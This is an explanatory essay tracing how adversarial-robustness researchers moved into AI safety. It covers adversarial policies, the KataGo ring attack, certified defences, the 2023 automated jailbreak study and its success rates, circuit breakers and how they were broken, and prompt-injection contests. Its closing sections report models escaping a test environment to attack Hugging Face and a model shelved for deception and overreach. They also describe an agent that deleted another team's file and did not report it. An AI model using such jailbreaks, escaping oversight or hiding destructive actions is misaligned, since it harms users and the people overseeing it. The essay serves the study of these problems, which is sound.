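Hendrycks explained his thinking in the *Alignment Newsletter* when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out in 2021. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, because safe systems would need many small improvements, more than the few people already worried about extinction could produce. He did not expect philosophical arguments to recruit that many researchers, so he proposed to win people over "with interesting problems" and to make safety work prestigious.

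The paper's wording followed from this plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because they thought it would put off most academics, and they only hinted at extinction or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". In the newsletter, Hendrycks explained the connections that the paper had left implicit. He wrote that adversarial robustness was needed against reward hacking, and that reliability in strange conditions was a simpler problem to work on as a step toward it. He also asked alignment researchers to stop sneering at people whose work served both present and future safety, such as those who study adversaries.

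Hendrycks wrote that he had started planning the document five years earlier, which would be 2016, the year of his first papers. His case shows that a technical paper may reveal little about its author's motives. The ImageNet-C paper presents the benchmark as a help in choosing classifiers for safety-critical uses and gives readers no reason to think of extinction. This made the benchmark easy to adopt, but it also makes the benchmark's popularity poor evidence that its users came to share Hendrycks's worries.

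After his doctorate he founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and became much more direct about AI risk. In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and TIME counted more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders among the signatories that year. The statement showed that concern about extinction had become respectable, but it didn't commit the signatories to any particular action.

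Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for $1 a year and no equity. His centre's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would intensify competition between developers. Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still applied, but that he expected xAI to matter and preferred to advise it. AI2050's *Community Perspective* describes him as the centre's executive director and an adviser to xAI and the data company Scale AI.

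He later returned to adversaries in work with Andy Zou and Zico Kolter, co-founders of the security company Gray Swan, on "circuit breakers", which stop a language model when internal signs of harmful content appear. He has also continued to build tests, including one for which doctoral students in virology photographed their laboratory benches and asked a model what to do next. The safety concern in this test is correct answers, rather than wrong ones as in ImageNet-C, because a model that can guide an expert through an experiment might also guide someone who wants to make a weapon.

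### Gleave and adversarial policies

Gleave worked in the group of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI to study how to keep advanced systems beneficial. Gleave was less sure of the danger than many people around him. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, he said the usual arguments moved too quickly from a superintelligent system to the death of humanity. He gave about a 10% chance that safety was as hard as its most pessimistic researchers believed, and a 20 to 30% chance that developers would solve it anyway. He thought the remaining risk was large enough to justify the work.

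One of his reasons was that, in his view, AI researchers were more interested in "flashy results" than in careful engineering. Systems that beat the best human players at complex games could still fail in surprising ways, and he did not trust researchers to make powerful systems reliable in time if those priorities didn't change.

Three months earlier, Gleave and five colleagues had released *Adversarial Policies*, a study of such failures. On the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP, 2020), he said the motivation was that an image classifier only produces a label, while people ultimately care about systems that act. Earlier researchers had attacked such systems by altering the pixels they received. Gleave and his colleagues assumed a more realistic attacker, who could not edit the victim's input and could only act as another player in the same world.

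The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contact games by competing against copies of themselves. The researchers stopped training a victim, then trained a new opponent against it by trial and error, with a reward for winning. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The trained blocker crumpled to the ground and waved its limbs instead of blocking, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86% of the games after less than 3% as much training as its victim.

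A further test showed that the blocker won because of what the runner saw. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by feeding it a fixed value, the runner won almost every game. They also trained a runner against this blocker, and it learned to handle it. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, they found a new blocker that beat it by tripping it.

### The attacks on KataGo

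The robots had never been especially good at their games, so stronger systems might not have such weaknesses. Gleave, Tony Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They thought Go would be a hard case for an attacker, because the whole purpose of a Go program is to withstand an opponent, and KataGo also looks ahead through many possible continuations before each move.

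Their attacker used a version of the same look-ahead search, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. An ordinary program searches as if its opponent would choose moves much as it does. Using KataGo's network let the attacker look for positions in which KataGo in particular would blunder.

The first version, from late 2022, tricked KataGo into ending games too early. This trick depended on a strict scoring rule for computer Go, and many players objected that the attacker would have lost under the usual human rules. Ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacker. The researchers then removed the option to win this way and trained another attacker, which found a much more serious flaw.

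In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also beat other leading Go programs without training against them. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

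Defences against the attack have done badly. KataGo's developer added examples of it to the program's training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested that version and two defences of their own. A newly trained attacker beat the developer's version in 91% of games. The team's first defence, a program put through several rounds of attack and retraining, lost 81%. Their second, which used a different kind of network called a vision transformer, lost 78%. All three programs resisted some older attacks, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the ring.

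This is strong evidence against the hope that models will become robust just by becoming very good at a task. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because Go programs can do nothing but play Go, and the ring seems to exploit a specific weakness in how they judge which stones are safe. A system with broader abilities might detect that something was wrong, but its developers would have to defend it against far more kinds of attack than are possible in Go.

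### FAR.AI

Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in 2022 to develop new research programmes in alignment, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. By 2023, FAR.AI's researchers had come to doubt that robustness was the main answer. They noted that the machine learning field had already put great effort into it and made modest progress. They were more interested in ways of aligning AI that would still work if some of the models involved could be fooled.

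The organisation now combines technical research with policy work and efforts to bring people into the field, including workshops. Nicholas Carlini spoke at one about his own change of direction. Its researchers have studied jailbreaks and built a toolkit to measure how much more dangerous a freely downloadable model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. Adam Gleave has recently turned to detecting and removing hidden or deceptive behaviour in leading models, according to his FAR.AI profile. He also sits on the board of METR, which is assessing OpenAI alongside Transluce, according to his AI2050 page.

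### Whether these were moves

All three changed topics and jobs, but there is little sign that any of them changed their aims. The evidence of a consistent aim is strongest for Steinhardt, whose essay predates his work on adversaries. Hendrycks's account of his 2016 plans comes from 2021 and later, but he wanted to conceal his reasons from reviewers, so little earlier evidence would be expected. Gleave's interview shows that he was concerned about AI at the time of his first well-known robustness paper, and his choice of research group suggests that the concern was older.

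Open Philanthropy employed Steinhardt and awarded fellowships to Hendrycks and Gleave, which could have encouraged them to describe ordinary robustness research as safety research. But this funding cannot explain what Steinhardt was doing in 2012, and academic reviewers gave all three a reason to play down their worries about AI risk. Robustness was useful to them because it bore on their long-term concern and they could publish it at leading conferences. For example, Gleave notes in his CV that the KataGo paper was among the top 10% of accepted papers at a major machine learning conference in 2023.

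They also left the topic, at least in part, when other work seemed a better way to reduce AI risk. Steinhardt turned to measurement and Gleave to deception, while Hendrycks added policy and tests of dangerous abilities. Their careers are therefore evidence that concern about AI led people into robustness, but offer little evidence that robustness leads people to safety. Gleave is a partial exception, because the standard arguments for AI risk had not fully convinced him, and the fragility of real systems was among the reasons he gave for taking the problem seriously.

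## From Aleksander Mądry's MIT group to OpenAI, from 2017

Unlike the Berkeley researchers, Aleksander Mądry took up robustness to make machine learning dependable enough to use. He worked on it for about six years before setting up a team at OpenAI to assess catastrophic risks. Two of his former doctoral students also work at OpenAI, and a third appears to have worked there. The three students wrote papers together, so their careers give some idea of how much shared training matters.

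### From graph algorithms to adversarial training

Mądry enrolled in computer science at the University of Wrocław hoping to program video games, but found he preferred the theory of algorithms. His 2011 dissertation at MIT solved several old problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). He took up machine learning only after joining MIT's faculty in 2015. "It seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why," he recalled in the MIT News article *Doing machine learning the right way*. In it, he worried about driverless cars, medical diagnosis and people overestimating what a model has learned, not about systems escaping human control.

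In 2017 Mądry and colleagues treated robustness as a problem in optimisation, in which the trainer prepares a network for the worst change an attacker may make to each picture. One difficulty is that adjusting the network also changes which attack is worst, so training against the current worst attack might not make progress. An older result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, gives conditions under which it does. If δ* is the worst permitted change for the current parameters θ, then

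∇θ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The trainer can treat the worst attack, δ*, as fixed while computing the next adjustment. Real networks don't meet the conditions exactly, because their loss has kinks, and no practical search is sure to find δ*. The method still worked, and the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

The harder of their two main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 of 256 levels. The network labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues called these results "still far from satisfactory".

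### Why the defence held up

Many other defences of the period made the gradient useless to an attacker without correcting the network's errors. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine recent defences, found that seven worked this way, and broke all seven at least in part. Mądry's defence was one of the other two, and its published claims held up in their tests.

One reason is that the 2017 team trained networks against projected gradient descent, an attack that starts from a random point near the picture and takes several steps, adjusting its direction as it goes. A network cannot resist it with a trick that works against one predictable change. When the team trained networks against large one-step changes instead, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

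The team also checked whether this attack came close to the true worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs ended at altered pictures that were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. A few much higher losses would have meant that a more patient attacker could find failures training had missed. The team conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. The fall from 50.0% to 45.8% with extra steps shows that the seven-step search used in training still fell a little short of the worst case.

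Robustness also depended on the network's size, because a robust network has to give the same answer for every permitted version of a picture, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. The CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times wider than the standard design. When the team trained a very small network on handwritten digits against the strong attack, the network gave every picture the same label.

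Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. They wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach", which was too optimistic, because the protection covered little beyond the threat model. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond the limit used in training. A year later, Gilmer and colleagues completely defeated the group's best network by changing the background of the images.

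### What the networks had learned

The group then asked why adversarial examples exist. The bibliography dblp lists at least three of the group's robustness papers at leading conferences in 2019. The doctoral students Dimitris Tsipras and Logan Engstrom co-wrote all three. The best known is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which they wrote with Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Brandon Tran and Mądry.

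In the central experiment, the researchers picked a random label for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard network gave that label, and filed it under the new label. To a person, the resulting collection was full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on this collection nevertheless labelled about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The faint patterns added to the dog must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats. The first network had learned cues that work on ordinary pictures but that people don't use, so its reliance on them was not a malfunction.

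Ilyas later called this behaviour "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, because the classifiers had a valid way of viewing the data that did not match the human one. The comparison works better for concepts than for goals. A classifier has no goals, so the experiment cannot show whether a system that acts in the world would pursue something its designers did not intend.

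### The Preparedness team

In March 2023, a biography for a congressional hearing, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), still described Mądry's research as an attempt to understand machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective". By December he was building the Preparedness team at OpenAI, and he explained its purpose in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023).

Mądry placed the Preparedness team between Safety Systems, which dealt with people who misuse OpenAI's own products, and Superalignment, which dealt with AI systems that might themselves harm people. Preparedness would study how the harm that people could do with AI changes as the technology improves, and would track four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. Autonomy fits his description less well than the other three, since an autonomous model might do harm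 without anyone intending it to.

The team's first task was to measure each risk in current models and forecast how it would develop. OpenAI would also set in advance the levels of risk at which it would stop releasing or developing a model. Security had to keep pace with the models' capabilities, because people have more reason to steal a more capable model. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would make recommendations, and the Preparedness team would report to it every month. Mądry also wanted safety drills to prepare people for emergencies.

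He warned his staff that they needed very good grounds for declaring that a risk was not yet real. Evaluators can carefully check everything that seems natural to check and still miss something important, and he named paranoia as a guiding principle. Tests of defences against adversarial examples have the same problem, because a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works unless the attacker searched well.

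An audience member objected that an advisory group made up of OpenAI employees would be biased by who chooses to work there. Mądry replied that he disliked groupthink and that the company was helping to build a community of outside auditors and red teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its failures). OpenAI's embedded assessments by outside organisations began three years later.

Mądry led the team for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on making models better at reasoning through hard problems. It told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the job looked much less prominent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the work "a new and (very) important research project", according to Verdict, which reported that the move was temporary. It isn't clear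 from the public evidence whether OpenAI moved him because it wanted him on the new project or to remove him from his old job.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over Preparedness. Candela later left Preparedness to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said at the time that it had put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of all safety governance. Mądry did not return to safety, and later announced he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report by The Verge.

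### His students and co-authors

The table covers seven people who wrote robustness papers with Mądry or helped him build tools for finding failures in vision models. The third column gives each person's latest role supported by good evidence, which may not be their current job.

| Researcher | Early work with Mądry | Latest confirmed role | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saachi Jain | Certified defence against altered patches | Head of safety at OpenAI | Safety |
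| Hadi Salman | The same defence, and objects that models recognise easily | Research lead at OpenAI | Capabilities |
| Dimitris Tsipras | The 2017 paper and its successors | Named author of an OpenAI report, 2024 | Unclear |
| Shibani Santurkar | The 2019 work on cues people don't use | Postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, now ended | Academic |
| Kai Xiao | A tool for debugging vision models | None confirmed after 2022 | Unclear |
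| Andrew Ilyas | The 2019 work on cues people don't use | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Academic |
| Aleksandar Makelov | The 2017 paper | None confirmed after MIT | Unclear |

Salman worked on robustness for two years at Microsoft before he joined Mądry's group. In one of his Microsoft papers, which Mądry lists among his own selected work, Salman and his colleagues designed patterns that make an object easier for a network to recognise, which could help a drone find its landing pad. They did this by following the gradient to lower the network's loss, the reverse of what an attacker does. On his own page, Salman describes his current work as "advancing the frontier of large language models". This is capabilities research, although he presents his doctorate as groundwork for safe and responsible deployment.

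Tsipras's role in AI safety is less clear. As a doctoral student he wanted to make systems "robust and reliable enough for real-world deployment", according to Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*. One of the Open Philanthropy grants that Catherine Olsson investigated then funded his robustness research at Stanford. A bibliography, *Dimitris Tsipras*, lists him as an author of the 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A system card reports a model's safety tests, but this one has more than 200 authors, so his authorship reveals little about his work at OpenAI.

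Santurkar also had an Open Philanthropy grant and moved from MIT to Stanford. She turned from images to language models, and in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) she and her colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The research didn't involve an attacker, but it is close to alignment because a model trained to follow human preferences has to follow some particular people's preferences. dblp lists Xiao as a co-author, with Mądry, Salman, Ilyas and Santurkar, of a 2022 paper on 3DB, a program that renders objects in many positions and settings to find out which ones a vision model gets wrong.

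Eric Wong, who wrote several papers with Jain, Salman and Mądry, stayed closer to adversarial robustness. At the University of Pennsylvania he worked on adversarial prompting, which means searching for text that makes a model fail when the attacker can see only the model's outputs. Engstrom, who described himself on his page as a final-year doctoral student at MIT, kept adversarial examples among his interests, along with choosing better training data and making training faster.

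### Saachi Jain's path to head of safety

Jain worked on computer vision for Tesla's Autopilot before starting her doctorate. In 2022 she, Salman and Wong shared first authorship of *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, with Mądry as the fourth author. They studied an attacker who can change one small square of a picture in any way, much like someone putting a sticker on a road sign.

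The defence never shows the classifier the whole picture. It shows one narrow vertical strip at a time, takes a vote on the label from each strip, and gives the picture the label with the most votes. If a patch is m pixels wide and each strip is b pixels wide, the patch can touch at most m + b − 1 strips. In the worst case, each of those votes moves from the right label to its closest rival, which shrinks the lead by two. No patch of that width can change the answer if

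lead > 2 × (m + b − 1)

Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. If the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 32 pixels wide, the patch touches at most 50 strips. If "dog" gets 170 votes and "cat" gets 54, the attacker can at most narrow the count to 120 against 104, so the answer is still "dog". The team's contribution was to use vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into tiles and can skip the blank ones, which greatly reduced the computation needed for the votes.

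Her next papers dealt with failures that occur without an attacker. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2023), she and her colleagues used a separate network to turn each picture into a list of numbers reflecting its content. For each class, they fitted a simple linear rule to separate the pictures a classifier got right from those it got wrong. If the classifier fails mainly on cats photographed outdoors, the rule picks out outdoor scenes, and developers can add more such pictures to the training data.

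At OpenAI, Jain became leader of the safety training team. On her own page, she says the team works on reasoning about safety, reliability, the safety of agents and deception by models. She and 14 others wrote *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes OpenAI's 2024 method for teaching models its safety rules. The researchers gave a model the written rules and a user's request, and had it reason about which rules applied before it answered. A second model scored the results. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the best examples, so that it learned to recall the rules. Further training rewarded answers that followed them.

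This differs from adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. A model that has learned the rule behind a refusal may also recognise an attack that was not in its training data. The researchers reported better resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse) and fewer refusals of harmless requests. The method depends on a model that reasons well, so safety research was hard to separate from capabilities research here.

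Two of her co-authors on that paper were Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, and Mia Glaese. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese as vice president of research and safety, and Heidecke left. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that "the demands on safety continue to increase", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety".

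In late September Jain explained publicly why OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or reached users. Her training team had worked on deception, among other subjects, but OpenAI's public account does not establish who decided to drop the release.

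### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team Mądry founded, and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. This was weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

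In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still formed a team. Preparedness had certainly lost its dedicated leader. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run it, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

In its original article, TNW objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI partly answered this by identifying one executive to whom the leaders report, but that executive also has many other duties. TNW also argued in favour of the change that specialists who work beside a model's developers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings nobody acts on. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold, so the process could still restrain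 the company, though it is unknown how much of that was due to the old team.

### Shared training and the employer's pull

Jain and Salman are the closest comparison in the group. They had the same supervisor, shared first authorship of a robustness paper and went to the same company, but Jain leads its safety work while Salman works on making its models more capable. Their training in robustness evidently prepared them for either job, since both require finding where a model fails and changing its training in response.

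OpenAI's decisions explain much of who ended up in safety. The company gave Mądry a safety team and then moved him to reasoning. Jain was already in safety, but became its head after a reorganisation and a run of departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke's exit and those of Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. A change of post does not necessarily reflect a change of belief. It is unclear whether Mądry drew his students to OpenAI, because most of their joining dates are not public and a leading laboratory was an obvious destination for any of them.

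Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, had earlier made grants for Mądry's and Tsipras's research. The group had already chosen the subject, so the grants are better evidence of why Open Philanthropy funded the work than of why the researchers did it.

Ilyas is better evidence that robustness research can itself persuade someone, because he draws the connection in his own words and no company assigned him to safety. But he was answering the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", which gives researchers a reason to present their earlier work as relevant. His answer shows that he now sees adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem, but not when he began to see them that way.

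## From image classifiers to jailbreaks, from 2023

Until about 2023, robustness researchers who described their work as AI safety mostly had to argue by analogy, because few people feared an attacker who made tiny changes to photographs. Chatbots connected their work to safety more directly. Companies had begun training language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and users quickly found jailbreaks that got the models to answer anyway.

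Gilmer and colleagues had objected in 2018 that researchers were studying attackers who did not exist. That objection did not apply to jailbreaks, because someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot has an obvious motive, can type anything and doesn't need to make the attempt look innocent to a human observer. Safety researchers also cared about jailbreaks, because what models refuse to provide would become more dangerous as models became more capable.

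Adversarial robustness and alignment overlapped partly because many language model researchers used "alignment" narrowly, to mean keeping a model from producing harmful content. A model could meet that standard and still pursue goals its designers did not intend, so a researcher could move from image classifiers to "aligned" chatbots without taking up that older concern.

Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University were among those who made the change early. Kolter and Fredrikson, both professors, had worked on defences for image classifiers. Zou, a doctoral student, had already worked on safety with Dan Hendrycks.

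### Kolter's certified defences

Kolter spent several years on certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. He worked on them with Eric Wong, who later wrote papers with Mądry's group. Their 2017 paper, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, argued that fooling a classifier even once could have extremely serious consequences, so a defence had to do more than resist the known attacks.

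Their networks consisted of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. A graph of the output therefore has a kink at zero, and thousands of kinks make the worst attack very hard to compute. If ℓ and u are the lowest and highest inputs an attacker can cause at a unit, with zero between them, Wong and Kolter replaced the kinked line with a triangle that encloses it:

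output ≥ 0, output ≥ input, output ≤ u × (input − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

For example, if ℓ is −1 and u is 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The triangles therefore include every output the network can produce, along with some it can't. They also turn the search for the worst case into a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. If even this exaggerated worst case leaves the label unchanged, no permitted attack can change it. The method sometimes flags a safe picture, but it never misses an adversarial one within the limit.

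Solving a linear programme for every picture would still take too long. Wong and Kolter found a slightly looser bound that takes about as much work to compute as one step of ordinary training, so they could train networks to keep it low. On handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the error rate above 5.8%. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proved a limit of 35% for the same task. Much of the improvement came from using deeper networks, which the earlier method could not handle.

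Provable defences did not work on full-size photographs until researchers tried randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has an ordinary network label each one, and returns the most common label. An attacker who alters the picture slightly also shifts the noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap so much that the vote changes only a little.

Other researchers had proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

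R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two labels have those probabilities, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 could alter the brightness of one pixel by half its range, or of 1,000 pixels by about four of 256 levels each.

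On ImageNet, the smoothed network labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 49% of pictures, it gave the right label and Cohen and colleagues could certify that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter it. For changes of up to 3, the figure fell to 12%. These guarantees are also statistical, because the method has to estimate the two probabilities from samples rather than compute them exactly.

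Fredrikson worked on a similar problem. Gray Swan's dated publication list, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, includes his 2021 paper with Klas Leino and Zifan Wang on networks with built-in robustness. Zou started differently. The same list shows that he worked with Hendrycks on the MMLU knowledge test, on forecasting world events and on whether agents behave morally in pursuit of rewards before he turned to jailbreaks.

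### The 2023 paper

In July 2023, Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang, with Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, published an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Earlier jailbreaks had mostly depended on human ingenuity, and attempts to automate them had worked poorly. The new method produced attacks that worked for many different harmful requests and carried over from freely downloadable models to commercial ones whose inner workings the researchers could not see.

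The researchers tried the attacks on 388 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of several attacks worked. By that count, 87% of the requests succeeded on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Without an attack, about 2% had succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues doubted that the lower rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 meant newer models were becoming robust. One of the models they had used to develop the attacks had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to carry over best between closely related models. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Similar detectors for images had always failed once attackers took them into account.

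Zou and colleagues drew a pessimistic lesson from the history of image classifiers. After a decade of research, developers almost never used the best defences, which took too much computation, made models less accurate on ordinary inputs and covered only a narrow class of attacks. Their examples were Mądry's adversarial training, the smoothing method Kolter had helped develop and the 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. The assessment is more credible because they were criticising some of their own methods. They suggested that developers look for alternatives to repairing a model that can already produce harmful content.

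Before publishing "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" in 2023, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They wrote that their findings would probably apply to other kinds of alignment, but their experiments tested only whether models produced forbidden content.

### Gray Swan and circuit breakers

Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, with Hendrycks also taking part. Fredrikson is its chief executive and Kolter its chief technical adviser. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it helps to test models before release.

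One of its first research projects was a new defence that tried to interrupt a model while it was producing a harmful answer, whatever had caused it to start. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in June 2024. Hendrycks and Maksym Andriushchenko, a robustness researcher, were among the co-authors.

As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its internal representations. The researchers kept one copy of a model unchanged and trained another. Let h be the unchanged model's representation of a piece of text and h′ the trained model's. Training lowers the quantity

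a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

The cosine cos(h, h′) is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering it moves the trained model away from the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The second term is the distance between the two lists, and keeping it small preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. When training starts, all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the weights a and b are equal. If the finished model begins a harmful answer, its changed internal state prevents it from continuing coherently.

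Unlike adversarial training, which needs examples of attacks, this method needs examples of harmful answers. The researchers argued that it would work even against attacks nobody had thought of, because different attacks lead to the same kinds of harmful answer.

In their tests on the language model Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the average success rate over nine kinds of attack and plain requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. An adversarially trained version of another model, Mistral, failed only 7.8% of the time against the 2023 attack, which its training had covered, but 68.7% of the time against a different one. For the version with circuit breakers instead, the rates were 11.2% and 17.5%.

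The strongest claims held up for about a month. In July, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the original tests with a better attack. In this test, an attacker with a copy of the model directly changes the numbers that represent its input, without having to find words that produce them. The original team had reported attack success rates of 9.6% for Llama 3 and 15.7% for Mistral. With a few simple, untuned improvements to the attack, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% for both.

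Schwinn and Geisler called this kind of attacker unrealistically strong for models that a company keeps on its own computers, but realistic for models that anyone can download. The same attack also defeated three models without circuit breakers, so the result shows that the original test was too weak but not that the defence was useless. Many defences for image classifiers had also been tested too weakly and later broken. Schwinn and Geisler also mentioned early reports that jailbreaks written by people got through, which is more worrying for the defence's practical value. The gains against the attacks in the original paper may still be real, but the claim that the defence withstands unforeseen attacks looks much weaker.

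### From contests to a test for cheating

In September 2024 Gray Swan opened the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by trying to break models' safeguards. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest some models from Chinese laboratories failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but skilled contestants could usually do it within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

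Models have become harder to break since then, and the contests now focus on agents, which browse the web and act for their users. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an agent will read during a task. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest on such attacks, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

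Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of another contest, held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. Even a 0.3% rate gives little protection against a patient attacker, who would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts if each had an independent 0.3% chance. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts vary with the attacker's skill.

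The company launched the tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Many measure resistance to attackers, but one measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. That benchmark is therefore much closer to the older alignment problem of reward hacking than jailbreak tests are.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

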